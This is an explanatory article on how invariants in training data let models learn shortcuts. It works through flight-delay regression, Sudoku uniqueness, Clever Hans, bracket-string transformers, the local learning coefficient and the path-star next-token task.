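# How invariants in training data let models learn shortcuts that exploit them

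## What a training-set invariant is and why training cannot rule out the shortcut

A model is a rule with adjustable numbers, and training tunes those numbers until the rule gives good answers on a collection of examples, the training set. An *invariant* of a training set is a structural statement that is true of every example in it, whether or not anyone intended it. For example, every X-ray may come from the same hospital, or every exam question may have an answer. A model can score perfectly on the training set with a rule that works only while the invariant holds. Such a rule is a *shortcut*. The *intended solution* is the rule or skill that the designers wanted the model to learn, and it can give the same answers as the shortcut on every training example.

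### Daytime flights and an overnight flight

Fariha, Tiwari and colleagues (2020), in *Conformance Constraint Discovery*, trained a linear regression on flight records from 2008 to predict how late a flight would arrive. This kind of model multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. The training data contained only daytime flights, meaning flights whose arrival time on the clock is later than their departure time. The model's predictions were off by an average of 18.89 minutes for other daytime flights and 80.54 minutes for overnight flights.

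Five rows from the records show what changed. All times are in one time zone, and the records give no arrival date.

| Flight | Departure | Arrival | Duration (min) | Arrival − departure − duration (min) | 0.01 × that (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2 | 14:30 | 18:20 | 230 | 0 | 0 |
| July 22 | 09:05 | 12:15 | 195 | −5 | −0.05 |
| June 6 | 10:20 | 12:20 | 115 | 5 | 0.05 |
| May 19 | 11:10 | 13:05 | 117 | −2 | −0.02 |
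| April 7 (overnight) | 22:30 | 06:10 | 458 | −1438 | −14.38 |

With times in minutes after midnight, the first flight gives 1100 − 870 − 230 = 0. The other daytime flights give results within five minutes of zero, and the small differences are noise in the records. The April flight gives 370 − 1350 − 458 = −1438. That is almost exactly one day (1440 minutes) below zero, because the plane landed after midnight, when the clock had restarted from zero.

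Adding 0.01 times this quantity to the output of any delay predictor changes its predictions for the four daytime flights by at most 0.05 minutes, or three seconds, which is negligible next to a typical error of 19 minutes. The prediction for the overnight flight changes by more than 14 minutes. With a multiplier of 0.05, the daytime predictions change by at most a quarter of a minute, while the overnight prediction changes by about 72 minutes. Daytime records therefore contain almost no information about which of these predictors is right.

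Ignoring the other inputs, a linear regression's prediction is a × arrival + b × departure + d × duration. On daytime flights, arrival is approximately departure plus duration, so the prediction is approximately (a + b) × departure + (a + d) × duration. Training can therefore determine the sums a + b and a + d, but not a itself. Raising a by 0.01 and lowering b and d by 0.01 each, the adjustment in the last column of the table, leaves both sums unchanged.

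It is harder to say how much of the fourfold jump in error comes from this freedom. Fariha and colleagues drew 1,000 flights from a mixture of daytime and overnight flights and ranked them by how badly they broke the daytime pattern. The flights that broke it badly all had large prediction errors, as did a few that obeyed it. This fits their explanation well, but overnight flights may also be harder to predict for unrelated reasons. Separating the two effects would require a comparison with a second model trained on both kinds of flight.

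### Why the training loss is the same for both rules

The argument does not depend on flights or on linear models. Let x stand for an input, and let c(x) be some quantity computed from the input alone that equals zero on every training example. Let f be the intended solution and h any function whatever. The rule

f(x) + h(x)c(x)

then gives the same output as f on every training example, because the second term vanishes there. The training loss is the average penalty for wrong answers on those examples, so it is also the same. This holds for every choice of h and every way of scoring errors, and it holds for any number of examples. Fariha and colleagues trained on 5.4 million rows. If the daytime pattern had been free of noise, those millions of rows would have left exactly as much freedom as the four in the table.

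Every rule that agrees with f while the invariant holds can be written as f + hc. Given such a rule g, setting h to (g − f)/c wherever c is not zero makes f + hc equal to g. *Underdetermination* means that two or more rules fit the training data equally well.

*Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2026) gives a version with yes-or-no quantities. A neural network learns to tell photos of cats from photos of dogs. Let x be 0 for a cat and 1 for a dog, and let y be 0 if the top-left pixel is red and 1 if it is yellow. Suppose that pixel is red in every training photo. The network may have learned x, as intended, or "x, reversed if y is 1". Both rules fit the training data perfectly, and a network can represent the second nearly as easily as the first. But when the top-left pixel is yellow, they always give opposite answers. The second rule can be written as x + (1 − 2x)y, which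 again has the form f + hc, with y as c.

Developers normally check a model on a held-out test set, a random portion of the data that they keep out of training. This set is *in-distribution*, meaning it comes from the same source as the training data. It therefore shares the invariant, so c is zero there too, and the shortcut and the intended solution get the same score. The flight predictor passed this check, with an average error of 18.95 minutes on its training flights and 18.89 on new daytime ones. *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization* points out that the mathematical guarantees for learning that researchers developed in the 1980s have the same limit, because they assume that training and test examples come from the same distribution.

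A *constraint-violating probe* is a test input that breaks the invariant, so that the shortcut and the intended solution give different answers. *Out-of-distribution* inputs, which come from a different source than the training data, don't always do this. For example, daytime flights from another year would be out-of-distribution, but c would still be close to zero. The cleanest probe is a *matched pair*, made up of an ordinary input and a copy altered only to break the invariant. If we write the April flight's arrival as 30:10, counting on past midnight, the quantity in the table is 2. If we write it as 06:10, the quantity is −1438. The flight's delay is the same either way, but the linear predictor's two answers differ by 1440 × a, so we can use the pair to measure a, which training did not determine.

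A *partial-input baseline* is a model trained with part of the input withheld, to see how much of the task can be solved without it. A daytime predictor trained without the arrival column performs almost as well, because departure plus duration supplies the same information. This is a sign that a model could do well on the training data without handling arrival times correctly.

When several rules fit the training data, *inductive bias* determines which one the model learns. Inductive bias is whatever in the architecture and training procedure favours one of those rules over another. Every learner needs it because, as *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) explains, deduction alone does not establish any relationship between the cases in a data set and the cases outside it, so every prediction about new cases rests on an assumption about structure.

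Endlessly many rules fit any finite training set, with or without an invariant. Ordinarily, more data from the same source will eventually include cases on which a wrong rule fails. But when an invariant holds throughout the source, the shortcut and the intended rule disagree only on inputs that the source never produces, so collecting more of the same data does not help.

A general preference for simple rules doesn't reliably help either. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) gives the example of a training set made of all strings of 0s and 1s up to length four. If the intended pattern is a run of 0s followed by equally many 1s, a lookup rule that accepts only 01 and 0011 is correct on every training string but fails on 000111. Choosing a short rule that fits the training data is sound for new data from the same domain, but outside that domain the shortest such rule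 may be the shortcut.

### What a few exceptions change

A *near-invariant* is a statement true of almost every training example, with a few exceptions. It resembles an invariant closely in most summaries of a data set, but it acts differently on training. Let e be the share of examples that break the pattern. The shortcut and the intended solution agree on all the others, so the gap between their losses comes entirely from the exceptions:

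loss of shortcut − loss of intended solution = e × (average extra loss on the exceptions).

If the shortcut fails about equally badly on each exception, its penalty is proportional to e. When e = 0, the penalty is zero, however badly the shortcut would fail outside the training data.

Suppose one in a thousand of the 5.4 million training rows, or 5,400 flights, had been overnight flights. If the original predictor was right about them, adding 0.01 times the quantity in the table would raise the average error by 0.001 × 14.38, or about 0.014 minutes. This increase is tiny, but it would consistently push training towards removing the extra term, and the push would grow with the multiplier. It might not be enough, because a flexible model can memorise a handful of exceptions and keep the shortcut for everything else. This is one reason to treat the proportionality as rough.

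Noise, by contrast, need not break an invariant. The daytime flights scatter by a few minutes around zero, but all four satisfy the statement "the three numbers agree to within five minutes", so it is an invariant of those four rows even though the underlying quantity is only approximately constant.

Fariha and colleagues also tested the effect of gradually adding exceptions to the training data. They trained a classifier to recognise which of 15 people was wearing a set of motion sensors, using only data from lying, sitting and standing. Its accuracy fell when the people walked or ran, but this drop gradually shrank as the team mixed walking and running data into the training set. We would expect this from the formula, although the added data also taught the classifier directly about walking and running, so the result does not isolate the effect of penalising the shortcut.

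*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) trained models on abstract rules in which symbols fill particular roles. It varied how strongly individual symbols were associated with individual roles in training, from 0% bias to 100%, and then tested the models with the assignments reversed. With a small vocabulary of 100 symbols, models trained with no bias handled the reversed prompts well, but models trained at 100% bias failed. With a larger vocabulary, models handled the reversed prompts at every level of bias, including 100%. So a pattern that has no exceptions in the training data lets a model learn the shortcut but doesn't guarantee that it will, and other features of the data can affect whether it does.

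### The Sudoku solver who assumes one answer

People use invariants too, sometimes deliberately. A Sudoku is a 9 × 9 grid that the solver fills so that each row, column and 3 × 3 box contains every digit from 1 to 9 once. By convention, published puzzles have exactly one solution, and experienced solvers exploit this.

Suppose four empty cells form the corners of a rectangle that spans two rows, two columns and two boxes. Three of them can hold only 1 or 2, and the fourth can hold 1, 2 or 5. If the fourth cell held a 1 or a 2, swapping the 1s and 2s around the rectangle would give a second valid solution. The puzzle has only one solution, so the fourth cell must be 5.

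For a published puzzle the deduction is sound. But suppose the setter has left out a clue by mistake, and the grid has exactly two solutions, which differ only in that swap. Both solutions have a 1 or a 2 in the fourth cell, so the deduction, which puts a 5 there, leaves the grid with no solution. Scores on any number of published puzzles would not distinguish a solver who relies on this step from one who works only from the rows, columns and boxes. The main visible difference would be that the first solver is faster. Mašulović (2026) notes in *Deducibility in Sudoku* that techniques which assume uniqueness can shorten the solving time considerably.

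Sudoku players have argued about whether a solver may assume that a puzzle has only one solution. Purists object unless the setter has promised one. Others believe that any conclusion reached from that assumption can also be reached without it. Mašulović answers the question with a logical system in which uniqueness is an axiom and a puzzle has a unique solution exactly when it has a solution that can be deduced. Anyone looking for a deducible solution may therefore assume uniqueness.

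That seems right, but it assumes a particular task. A grid with two solutions has no single solution to deduce. If the task is to solve proper puzzles, assuming that the grid has only one solution is part of the intended method. That assumption becomes a shortcut if the task is to take any grid and report whether it has one solution, several or none. Training data made up only of published puzzles fit both tasks.

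### History of the idea

The problem is older than machine learning. In the early 1900s a German horse known as Clever Hans appeared to read, do sums and work out calendar dates, tapping out its answers with a hoof. A commission investigated the performances in 1904 and found no trickery. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst explained them in his 1907 book *Clever Hans*. In all the successful performances, the questioner knew the answer and the horse could see the questioner. Pfungst removed each of these conditions in turn.

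Hans tapped the number on a card correctly in 98% of 42 trials when the questioner knew it, but in only 8% of 49 trials when nobody present did. Pfungst alternated the two conditions, often with the same card, which makes the trials an early example of matched pairs. Hans tapped 14 times for an 8 that no one else could see, then 8 times when he was shown it again and the questioner knew the number. For sums, the horse's owner, Wilhelm von Osten, whispered one number in its ear and Pfungst whispered another, so neither man knew the total. Hans got 3 of 31 sums right this way, compared with 29 of 31 when they knew the total.

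Large blinders had a similar effect. Hans was right in 89% of 56 trials with the questioner in view and in 6% of 35 trials with the questioner hidden. The cue was a slight, involuntary upward jerk of the questioner's head when the taps reached the right number. In about a third of the earlier trials with smaller blinders, no one could tell whether Hans had peered round the edge. He answered 72% of these correctly. Anyone who counted them as trials without sight, as von Osten did, could conclude that Hans did not need to see the questioner.

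*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) groups many such failures in machine learning under one name and lists the Clever Hans effect among the older terms for the problem. It describes a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appear at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures arranged in the same way but fell to random guessing when the positions changed, because it had learned location instead of shape, which people would normally use. Counting white pixels would also have worked on the training pictures, since the moons were smaller. A convolutional network could not have learned the location shortcut, because the inductive bias of its architecture makes it treat a shape the same way wherever it appears.

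Geirhos and colleagues use "shortcut" more broadly than the definition above. They include rules that rest on correlations, such as recognising cows by the grass around them when most, but not all, of the cows in the training photos stand on grass. They also accept that which rule counts as intended depends on who is judging, much as in the Sudoku dispute.

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour et al., 2020) calls a training pipeline underspecified when it can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data from the training domain. Developers often treat such predictors as interchangeable, then find that some behave badly in real use. An invariant in the training data can leave a pipeline underspecified, and this case is easier to study because one can write down exactly which inputs will make the predictors disagree.

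## Bracket strings that fit two rules

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) used a fully controlled setting to study whether neural networks learn a shortcut or the intended solution. They built a training set of bracket strings with an exact invariant, trained 270 small networks on it, and tested each network on strings that broke the invariant.

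### Equal-Count and Nested

Each input is a string of opening and closing brackets, which the network must accept or reject. Let n be the length of the string, and let open(j) and close(j) be the numbers of opening and closing brackets among its first j symbols. Two rules fit the training data:

- *Equal-Count* accepts a string when open(n) = close(n).
- *Nested* accepts a string when open(n) = close(n) and open(j) ≥ close(j) for every j from 1 to n.

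Nested is the usual rule for brackets in algebra or code, where no bracket may close before it has opened. Li and colleagues scored the networks by this rule, so Nested is the intended solution and Equal-Count is the shortcut. The running balance, open(j) − close(j), shows where the two rules differ.

| String | Running balance | Equal-Count | Nested | Used in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | 1, 2, 1, 0 | accept | accept | training |
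| `()()` | 1, 0, 1, 0 | accept | accept | training |
| `((()` | 1, 2, 3, 2 | reject | reject | training |
| `()))` | 1, 0, −1, −2 | reject | reject | training |
| `())(` | 1, 0, −1, 0 | accept | reject | probes only |
| `))((` | −1, −2, −1, 0 | accept | reject | probes only |

The training set contains only strings that both rules accept and strings that both rules reject. Its invariant is that every string with equal counts is also properly nested.

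Only one in k + 1 equal-count strings of length 2k is nested. At length 20, that is 16,796 out of 184,756, so the training set omits ten of every eleven equal-count strings. The omitted strings make up about 16% of all strings of that length, so a random sample would have included some and broken the invariant almost at once.

As with the flight records, the shortcut equals the intended rule plus a term that is 0 on every training string. Let f be the intended rule, Nested, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Let c be 1 for strings with equal counts but wrong nesting and 0 for all others. The shortcut, Equal-Count, is then f + c.

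### How the 270 networks behaved

Li and colleagues generated 200,000 distinct strings of even length, from 2 to 40 symbols. Both rules accept one half of the strings and reject the other. They trained each network on the full set five times, for a total of one million examples.

The networks were transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer processes a sequence in layers, each containing several *attention heads*. At each position, a head takes a weighted average of information from that position and the ones before it. Li and colleagues varied the number of layers (one, two or three), the number of heads per layer (two or four) and the strength of *weight decay* (zero, 0.001 or 0.01), which shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. They trained each of the 18 combinations 15 times, varying the random starting weights and the order of the training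 strings.

All 270 networks reached at least 99% accuracy on new strings from the same source as the training data. The team then tested them on 1,000 constraint-violating probes, all with equal counts but wrong nesting. A network that follows Nested rejects every probe and scores 100%, while one that follows Equal-Count accepts them all and scores 0%.

Sixty-six networks scored exactly 0%. Another 28 scored at least 90%, though only three rejected every probe. Li and colleagues mapped the networks by their answers to individual probes and found one cluster around each rule, which they take as support for the view that a network either follows a rule or doesn't. But most of the two- and three-layer networks scored between the extremes, which means many of them apply Nested only approximately.

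A third cluster, which nobody had designed, contained 18 networks that accepted a probe exactly when it began with an opening bracket. They scored about 55% because about 55% of the probes begin with a closing bracket. These networks can't have used the same rule on ordinary strings. That rule accepts every nested string, but it also accepts about half of the strings that should be rejected, so it would be right only about 75% of the time.

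In the notation above, these networks computed f + hc, where h is 1 if the string starts with an opening bracket and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues suggest that this h is left over from early training, when checking the first symbol was a useful first guess. On their account, the networks later learned to override that guess on familiar strings but not on unfamiliar ones. Consistent with this, many one-layer networks that ended up following Equal-Count had the same 55% probe score earlier in training.

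### What decided between the rules

Depth had the clearest effect. None of the 90 one-layer networks learned Nested. Eighteen of them made up the first-symbol group, and the other 72 followed Equal-Count. Two-layer networks tended most strongly towards Nested, and three-layer networks varied most.

*The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives a construction that suggests why one layer was not enough. If an opening bracket counts as +1 and a closing bracket as −1, a head that weights all positions up to j equally computes the running balance at j, divided by j. The first layer can therefore detect whether the balance is negative at each position, and the second layer can add up these violations. With only one layer, the same method gives the balance at the end of the string, which is enough for Equal-Count, but there is no second layer to add up the violations.

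The construction shows that two layers are enough, but it does not rule out that one could work. *Knee-Deep in C-RASP* (2025) proves more generally that each added layer lets transformers with fixed numerical precision recognise languages that shallower ones cannot. That result concerns strings of unlimited length, whereas these networks only had to handle strings of up to 40 symbols. Still, the pattern is plausible, and limited depth can also lead a model to use a heuristic on graph problems.

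Weight decay favoured Equal-Count in one- and three-layer networks and Nested in two-layer networks. It also eliminated the first-symbol group, which contained only one-layer networks trained without weight decay. If weight decay favours simple solutions, as people often say, then which of these two rules counts as simpler depends on the network.

The number of heads made no significant difference, but chance had a large effect. In the most extreme case, changing only the starting weights or only the order of the training strings moved the probe score by more than 90 percentage points. Disagreement this large between networks trained on the same data can help reveal an invariant. Training time also mattered, since the networks that settled on Nested often did so long after they had mastered the training task.

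Li and colleagues also trained LSTMs, an older type of network that reads a string one symbol at a time and updates a memory after each. Every LSTM that mastered the training task scored above 60% on the probes, so none learned Equal-Count. The running memory may make it easy to track the balance. Changing the architecture therefore changed the mix of rules that models learned from the same ambiguous data.

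### Turning English statements into questions

Linguists have long used a similar ambiguity to study how children learn grammar. To turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into a question, a speaker moves "does" to the front: "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" Two rules produce this question. The linear rule moves the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, and the hierarchical rule moves the auxiliary of the main clause.

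The two rules produce different questions from "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move." The hierarchical rule gives "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?", which is correct English. The linear rule gives "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" If every question in the training set comes from a sentence whose first auxiliary belongs to the main clause, the data fit both rules.

Li and colleagues analysed 79 transformers trained on such data, which had six layers and about 19 million parameters each and differed essentially only in their random seeds. All had perfect accuracy on ordinary sentences, but on the probe sentences they again separated into one cluster for each rule.

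The training procedure came from *Sometimes I am a Tree* (Qin, Saphra and Alvarez-Melis, 2024), which had found that the rule a network learns can depend on examples outside the ambiguous task. Half of the standard training set consists of statements that the network only has to copy. These may include sentences like the one about the unicorn who doesn't sing, because copying such a sentence does not show how to turn it into a question. Qin and colleagues changed only the copied sentences and trained 50 networks on each version. When none of the copied sentences had a clause between the subject and its verb, all 50 networks failed to learn the hierarchical rule. When all of the copied sentences had one, most networks learned the rule.

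Mixtures of the two sentence types gave less predictable results. More of the networks switched back and forth during training, and those that settled scored either 0% or 100% on the probes. When the copied sentences had fewer than five different structures, networks memorised those structures instead of applying either rule consistently. With at least 50 structures, they reliably settled on one rule.

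A single network can contain both rules. Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, removed selected attention heads from trained networks and found that one part of a network could follow the linear rule while another followed the hierarchical one. Both parts persisted throughout training, even when the network as a whole mostly followed one rule. When the team added training examples that fit only the hierarchical rule, the part that followed the linear rule disappeared, as we would expect if it had persisted because the data were ambiguous.

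### Predicting the rule without using a probe

Probes show which rule a network has learned, but only if someone already knows what to test. Li and colleagues asked whether they could predict a network's answers to the probes from its attention on ordinary strings.

They looked at the marker that ends each string, where the network produces its answer. In the string `())(((`, the running balance is 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 2, so only the third position, where the balance is negative, violates the nesting condition. They counted a head as *hierarchical* if its attention cleanly separated violating positions from the others, in either direction, on at least 80% of the strings that contained both kinds. Training strings can contain violations even though Equal-Count never needs to check for them.

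Among the 180 two- and three-layer networks, 96% of those with a hierarchical head scored above 50% on the probes. About a third of the networks that scored above 50% had no such head.

Comparing the attention patterns with the training settings shows how much the patterns add. A predictor's score is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen Nested network above a randomly chosen network of another kind, so guessing scores 0.5.

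| Information used to predict | Networks with familiar settings | Networks with an unfamiliar depth and weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Presence of a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If someone has already probed many networks with the same settings, the settings alone are a better guide than the attention patterns, which are more useful when the settings are new.

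Li and colleagues used *ablation*, which means disabling part of a network to see what changes, to test whether hierarchical heads carry out the Nested rule. They forced every head to spread its attention evenly over all earlier positions. The construction in *The Transformer Cookbook* uses this kind of even attention to compute the balance, so a model could still follow Nested after this intervention.

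The effect of ablation depended on the type of head. Some heads consistently attend more to violations, and networks with these heads scored lower on the probes after ablation. A more common type, which Li and colleagues call sign-matching, attends to violations if the string's final position is a violation and to the other positions otherwise. Networks with sign-matching heads scored higher after ablation, so these heads were suppressing Nested even though their presence predicted it.

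The definition of a sign-matching head offers a possible explanation. Every probe ends with a balance of zero, so its final position is never a violation, and the head attends to other positions that aren't violations. This could keep the rest of the network from receiving the evidence it needs to reject the string. Li and colleagues leave the cause open, suggesting that these heads are either a side effect of learning Nested or a mechanism that malfunctions on unfamiliar strings.

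The same ablation lowered accuracy on ordinary strings by only 0.6 percentage points on average, and its effects on ordinary strings and on probes were only weakly correlated. A researcher who tested only ordinary strings could easily conclude that the attention patterns hardly mattered.

In the question-formation networks, the corresponding pattern was a head that attends to the main clause's auxiliary just before the question begins. This pattern also predicted the hierarchical rule, with a score of 0.76 on the measure in the table. But disabling these heads had almost no effect on either ordinary sentences or probes. Li and colleagues therefore treat the bracket networks as proof that suppression can happen, and don't claim that it is typical.

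### The local learning coefficient

Simplicity may explain why training favours one rule when both have the same loss. Ahuja and colleagues found that transformers tended to learn the hierarchical rule on data sets where a hierarchical grammar gave the simpler explanation. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) returned to the bracket task with a measure of simplicity that applies directly to a network's weights.

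Imagine changing all of a trained network's weights slightly. In some solutions almost any change makes the loss noticeably worse, while in others the weights can shift a long way in many directions with little effect. The *local learning coefficient*, written λ, measures this. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, define it through the volume V(ε) of nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's. In the simplest case, as ε becomes small,

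V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ.

A lower λ therefore means more of the nearby settings work almost as well. Lau and colleagues illustrate this with two losses that each depend on two weights. For the loss w₁² + w₂², which forms a round bowl, λ is 1, so halving ε halves the volume. For w₁²w₂⁴, which has long flat valleys, λ is ¼, so halving ε reduces the volume by only about 16%.

The link to model choice comes from Bayesian statistics. A Bayesian learner starts with a probability for every possible setting of the weights, then adjusts these probabilities according to how well each setting predicts the data. The *free energy* F of a region of settings is minus the logarithm of the weight that the region receives, before the learner rescales everything to add up to 1. Lower free energy thus means higher probability. For a region around a solution with average training loss L, after n examples,

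F = nL + λ log n + smaller terms.

If two solutions A and B have equal loss, the first term cancels when we compare them. Ignoring the smaller terms, the odds in favour of A are n raised to the power λ_B − λ_A. With 200,000 examples and a difference of 0.5, the odds are about 450 to 1. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) applies the same comparison to grokking, in which a network suddenly begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training data.

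The formula also shows how a few exceptions to an invariant could change the outcome. Suppose 200 of the 200,000 examples broke the invariant, and each added 1 to the shortcut's total loss. The first term would then be 200 higher for the shortcut. Since log n is about 12.2, the shortcut's λ would have to be lower by more than 16 to make up for this.

However, the formula describes Bayesian learning, and developers train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Wang and Murfet acknowledge that the link between the two is a hypothesis. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, calls the link a central open question and adds that the theory does not guarantee that the favoured solution is the intended one. If the shortcut has the lower coefficient, the theory predicts that a Bayesian learner will favour it.

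### Changing the choice while keeping the invariant

The local learning coefficient depends on the training data as well as on the rule, so Wang and Murfet had a way to influence which rule a network learns without adding any strings on which the rules disagree. For 30 of Li and colleagues' networks, they estimated how much each of 1,024 training strings would raise or lower the network's coefficient if given more weight. They then compared the three networks closest to Nested with the three closest to Equal-Count.

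Two kinds of string stood out. "Almost nested" strings, such as `(())))`, would be properly nested without their last two closing brackets. The estimates suggested that more of these would raise the coefficient of Nested. "Almost equal" strings, such as `))((((`, have two more brackets of one kind than of the other, and their running balance is below zero at least as often as above it. The estimates suggested that more of these would raise the coefficient of Equal-Count. Both rules reject both kinds of string.

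For one new training set, Wang and Murfet replaced 36,600 of the 100,000 rejected strings with almost-nested ones. For another, they replaced about two thirds of the rejected strings with almost-equal ones. They trained 100 networks on each of these sets and 100 on the original.

| Training set | Mean probe accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.310 |
| More almost-nested strings | 0.004 |
| More almost-equal strings | 0.497 |

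With more almost-nested strings, all 100 networks learned Equal-Count. Measurements on 15 of the older networks agreed with the theory. On the new data, the coefficient rose substantially for networks that followed Nested and hardly changed for those that followed Equal-Count.

The second change was meant to raise the coefficient of Equal-Count. It moved behaviour in the intended direction, but it lowered the coefficients of all the networks instead. Those of the Nested networks fell furthest, so the gap between the rules still shifted in favour of Nested. Wang and Murfet suggest that their estimates, which strictly apply only to tiny changes in the data, may not have held when they replaced so many strings.

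The behavioural result is better supported than its explanation. The mix of training strings strongly affected which rule the networks learned, even though every version of the data fit both rules perfectly. But Wang and Murfet compared only these three training sets. Retraining on other mixes, including some that leave the gap between the coefficients unchanged, would show more clearly whether the coefficient determines which rule the networks learn or is only correlated with it.

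### What small synthetic models can establish

These experiments show that near-perfect accuracy on data from the training source doesn't determine which rule a network has learned. The researchers could show this because they knew both rules exactly, could generate unlimited probes and could train hundreds of networks. They could also vary one possible cause at a time, which is rarely feasible with a large model.

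These experiments don't show how often large models learn shortcuts, or which settings would prevent it. The effect of weight decay reversed between two layers and three, so there is little reason to expect any setting to have the same effect in a model with dozens of layers. Li and colleagues also expect larger models to vary less from seed to seed and to depend less on individual attention heads, which would make their method harder to apply. Theorists can't yet calculate the probability that a two-layer network follows the shortcut when its training data fit two rules. Levine lists this as an open problem, and it is unsolved even for a network of width two.

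*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition to test whether the approach works on advanced mathematical models. Entrants examine a model that has solved an olympiad-level problem and predict whether it will also solve altered versions. In early trials on a model with eight billion parameters, a classifier that read the model's internal state was right 58% of the time (±7.5 points), compared with 50% for guessing. Another classifier, which used signs of the model's confidence as it reasoned, was right 69% of the time (±10 points).

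## Multi-step problems whose training text gives the next step away

The bracket networks gave a single yes-or-no answer, but language models write longer answers one *token* (a word, number or fragment of text) at a time. Developers usually train them by *teacher-forcing*, in which the model receives the correct text up to each position and has to predict the next token. This procedure guarantees that everything before the token to be predicted is correct, which is a strict invariant that holds for text on any subject. In use, however, a model continues from text it wrote itself, including any mistakes.

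### The path-star task

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) introduces a puzzle in which this invariant makes training fail. The puzzle uses a star-shaped graph with a start node in the centre and D arms, each a single chain of nodes. The model receives the graph's edges in random order, along with the start node and a target, the last node of one arm. It must write out that arm from start to target.

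Suppose the start is 7 and the three arms are 7→2→9→4, 7→5→1→8 and 7→3→6→0. The numbers are arbitrary labels that change from graph to graph. If the target is 8, the answer is 7, 5, 1, 8.

| Correct text so far | Next node | Edges leaving the last node |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 5 | 7→2, 7→3, 7→5 |
| 7, 5 | 1 | 5→1 |
| 7, 5, 1 | 8 | 1→8 |

The intended solution is to trace the arm back from the target, from 8 to 1 to 5, before writing anything. The shortcut is to find the edge that leaves the last node and write the node at its other end. As long as the text so far is correct, both rules give the same answer for every node after the first. Only the first node is hard, because three edges leave the start and the shortcut doesn't determine which one to follow.

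In the earlier examples, a shortcut gave wrong answers on inputs that broke the invariant. Edge-following instead does harm through its effect on training. When the trained model is used, edge-following would still give the right later nodes, provided the first node was right.

Edge-following is simple, and models learn it early. After that, the loss on the later nodes is close to zero, so training on them no longer pushes the model towards tracing backwards. It would if the model were not given the correct text so far. To predict the 1, the model would then have to look up which node leads to 8, and to predict the 5, it would have to repeat that lookup once more. Training on each node would teach it one more step of the intended solution. A model that follows edges and guesses the first node has a loss of log D on that node and zero on the rest. In the example, it would predict 78% of the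 nodes correctly when given the correct text so far, but it would write only a third of the arms correctly.

The first node is then the only remaining source of training signal, and a poor one. Bachmann and Nagarajan treat the intended solution as a sequence of small operations, with the model picking each from a set of candidates. If one operation is wrong, the trace ends at an arbitrary point, so the answer is no better than a guess. With ten candidates for each of four operations, there are 10,000 sequences to search, and the model gets no reward for partial progress. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove that, under certain assumptions, the time needed grows exponentially with the number of operations.

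Their experiments fit this account. They used 200,000 graphs of a fixed shape to train a small transformer, the larger pretrained GPT-2 Large, and a Mamba model, which uses a running memory instead of attention. The models reached perfect accuracy on the training graphs, which means they had memorised the first nodes. On new graphs of the same shape, the models wrote the correct arm about 1/D of the time.

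Bachmann and Nagarajan also broke the constraint by replacing the first node with a random neighbour of the start. In almost all settings, the models then followed the wrong arm to its end nearly 100% of the time. This confirms that they follow edges. However, a model that could also trace backwards might do the same after a forced mistake, because no edge leads back to the right arm. The 1/D accuracy on the first node is stronger evidence that the models never learned the intended solution.

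Two changes to training helped. In the first, models wrote the arm in reverse, from target to start. Each node then had only one possible successor, and even models trained from scratch could solve the task. In the second, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the correct text so far with a meaningless placeholder. Most models then failed to fit even the training data, but on some easier graphs models learned the whole task, including the first node. They learned the nodes nearest the target first, as we would expect if learning each node helped them work one more step backward.

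### When more supervision makes a task harder

Bachmann and Nagarajan blamed next-token training and suggested that it could cause similar failures in harder tasks, such as planning a story. Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, found that models could learn the task with teacher-forcing in other settings and that part of the difficulty came from how the graph was presented. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, showed that ordinary left-to-right language models can also learn the task.

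Frydenlund calls this problem "supervision adulteration." Because the model is given the edge list and the correct text so far, most of the answer trains it to look up single edges, and only one token trains it on the actual task.

Frydenlund trained small eight-layer transformers on 100 million freshly generated graphs, with two to five arms of five to 15 nodes, counting the start. With standard training, the models failed even on graphs with only nine nodes in total. Several changes made at least the smaller graphs learnable:

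| Change to training | What happens to edge-following | What the model can practise instead |
|---|---|---|
| Hide or replace some of the earlier nodes | Fails where the previous node is missing | Crossing several edges at once |
| Rank all the remaining nodes at each position | Gives only the nearest one | Looking further ahead |
| Train on arms that branch, test on plain stars | Fails at some steps | Small choices between two branches |
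| Name any node on the arm as the target | Still works | Tracing back over short distances |
| Mix graphs with different arm lengths | Still works | Tracing back over short distances |

The last two rows matter most for the explanation because models learn the first node even though the invariant and the shortcut are unchanged. If the named target is only two steps from the start, a model needs one backward lookup to find the first node, and it can then learn to handle more distant targets. Frydenlund concludes that a model needs easier versions of the hard step, and that blocking the shortcut is just one way to provide them.

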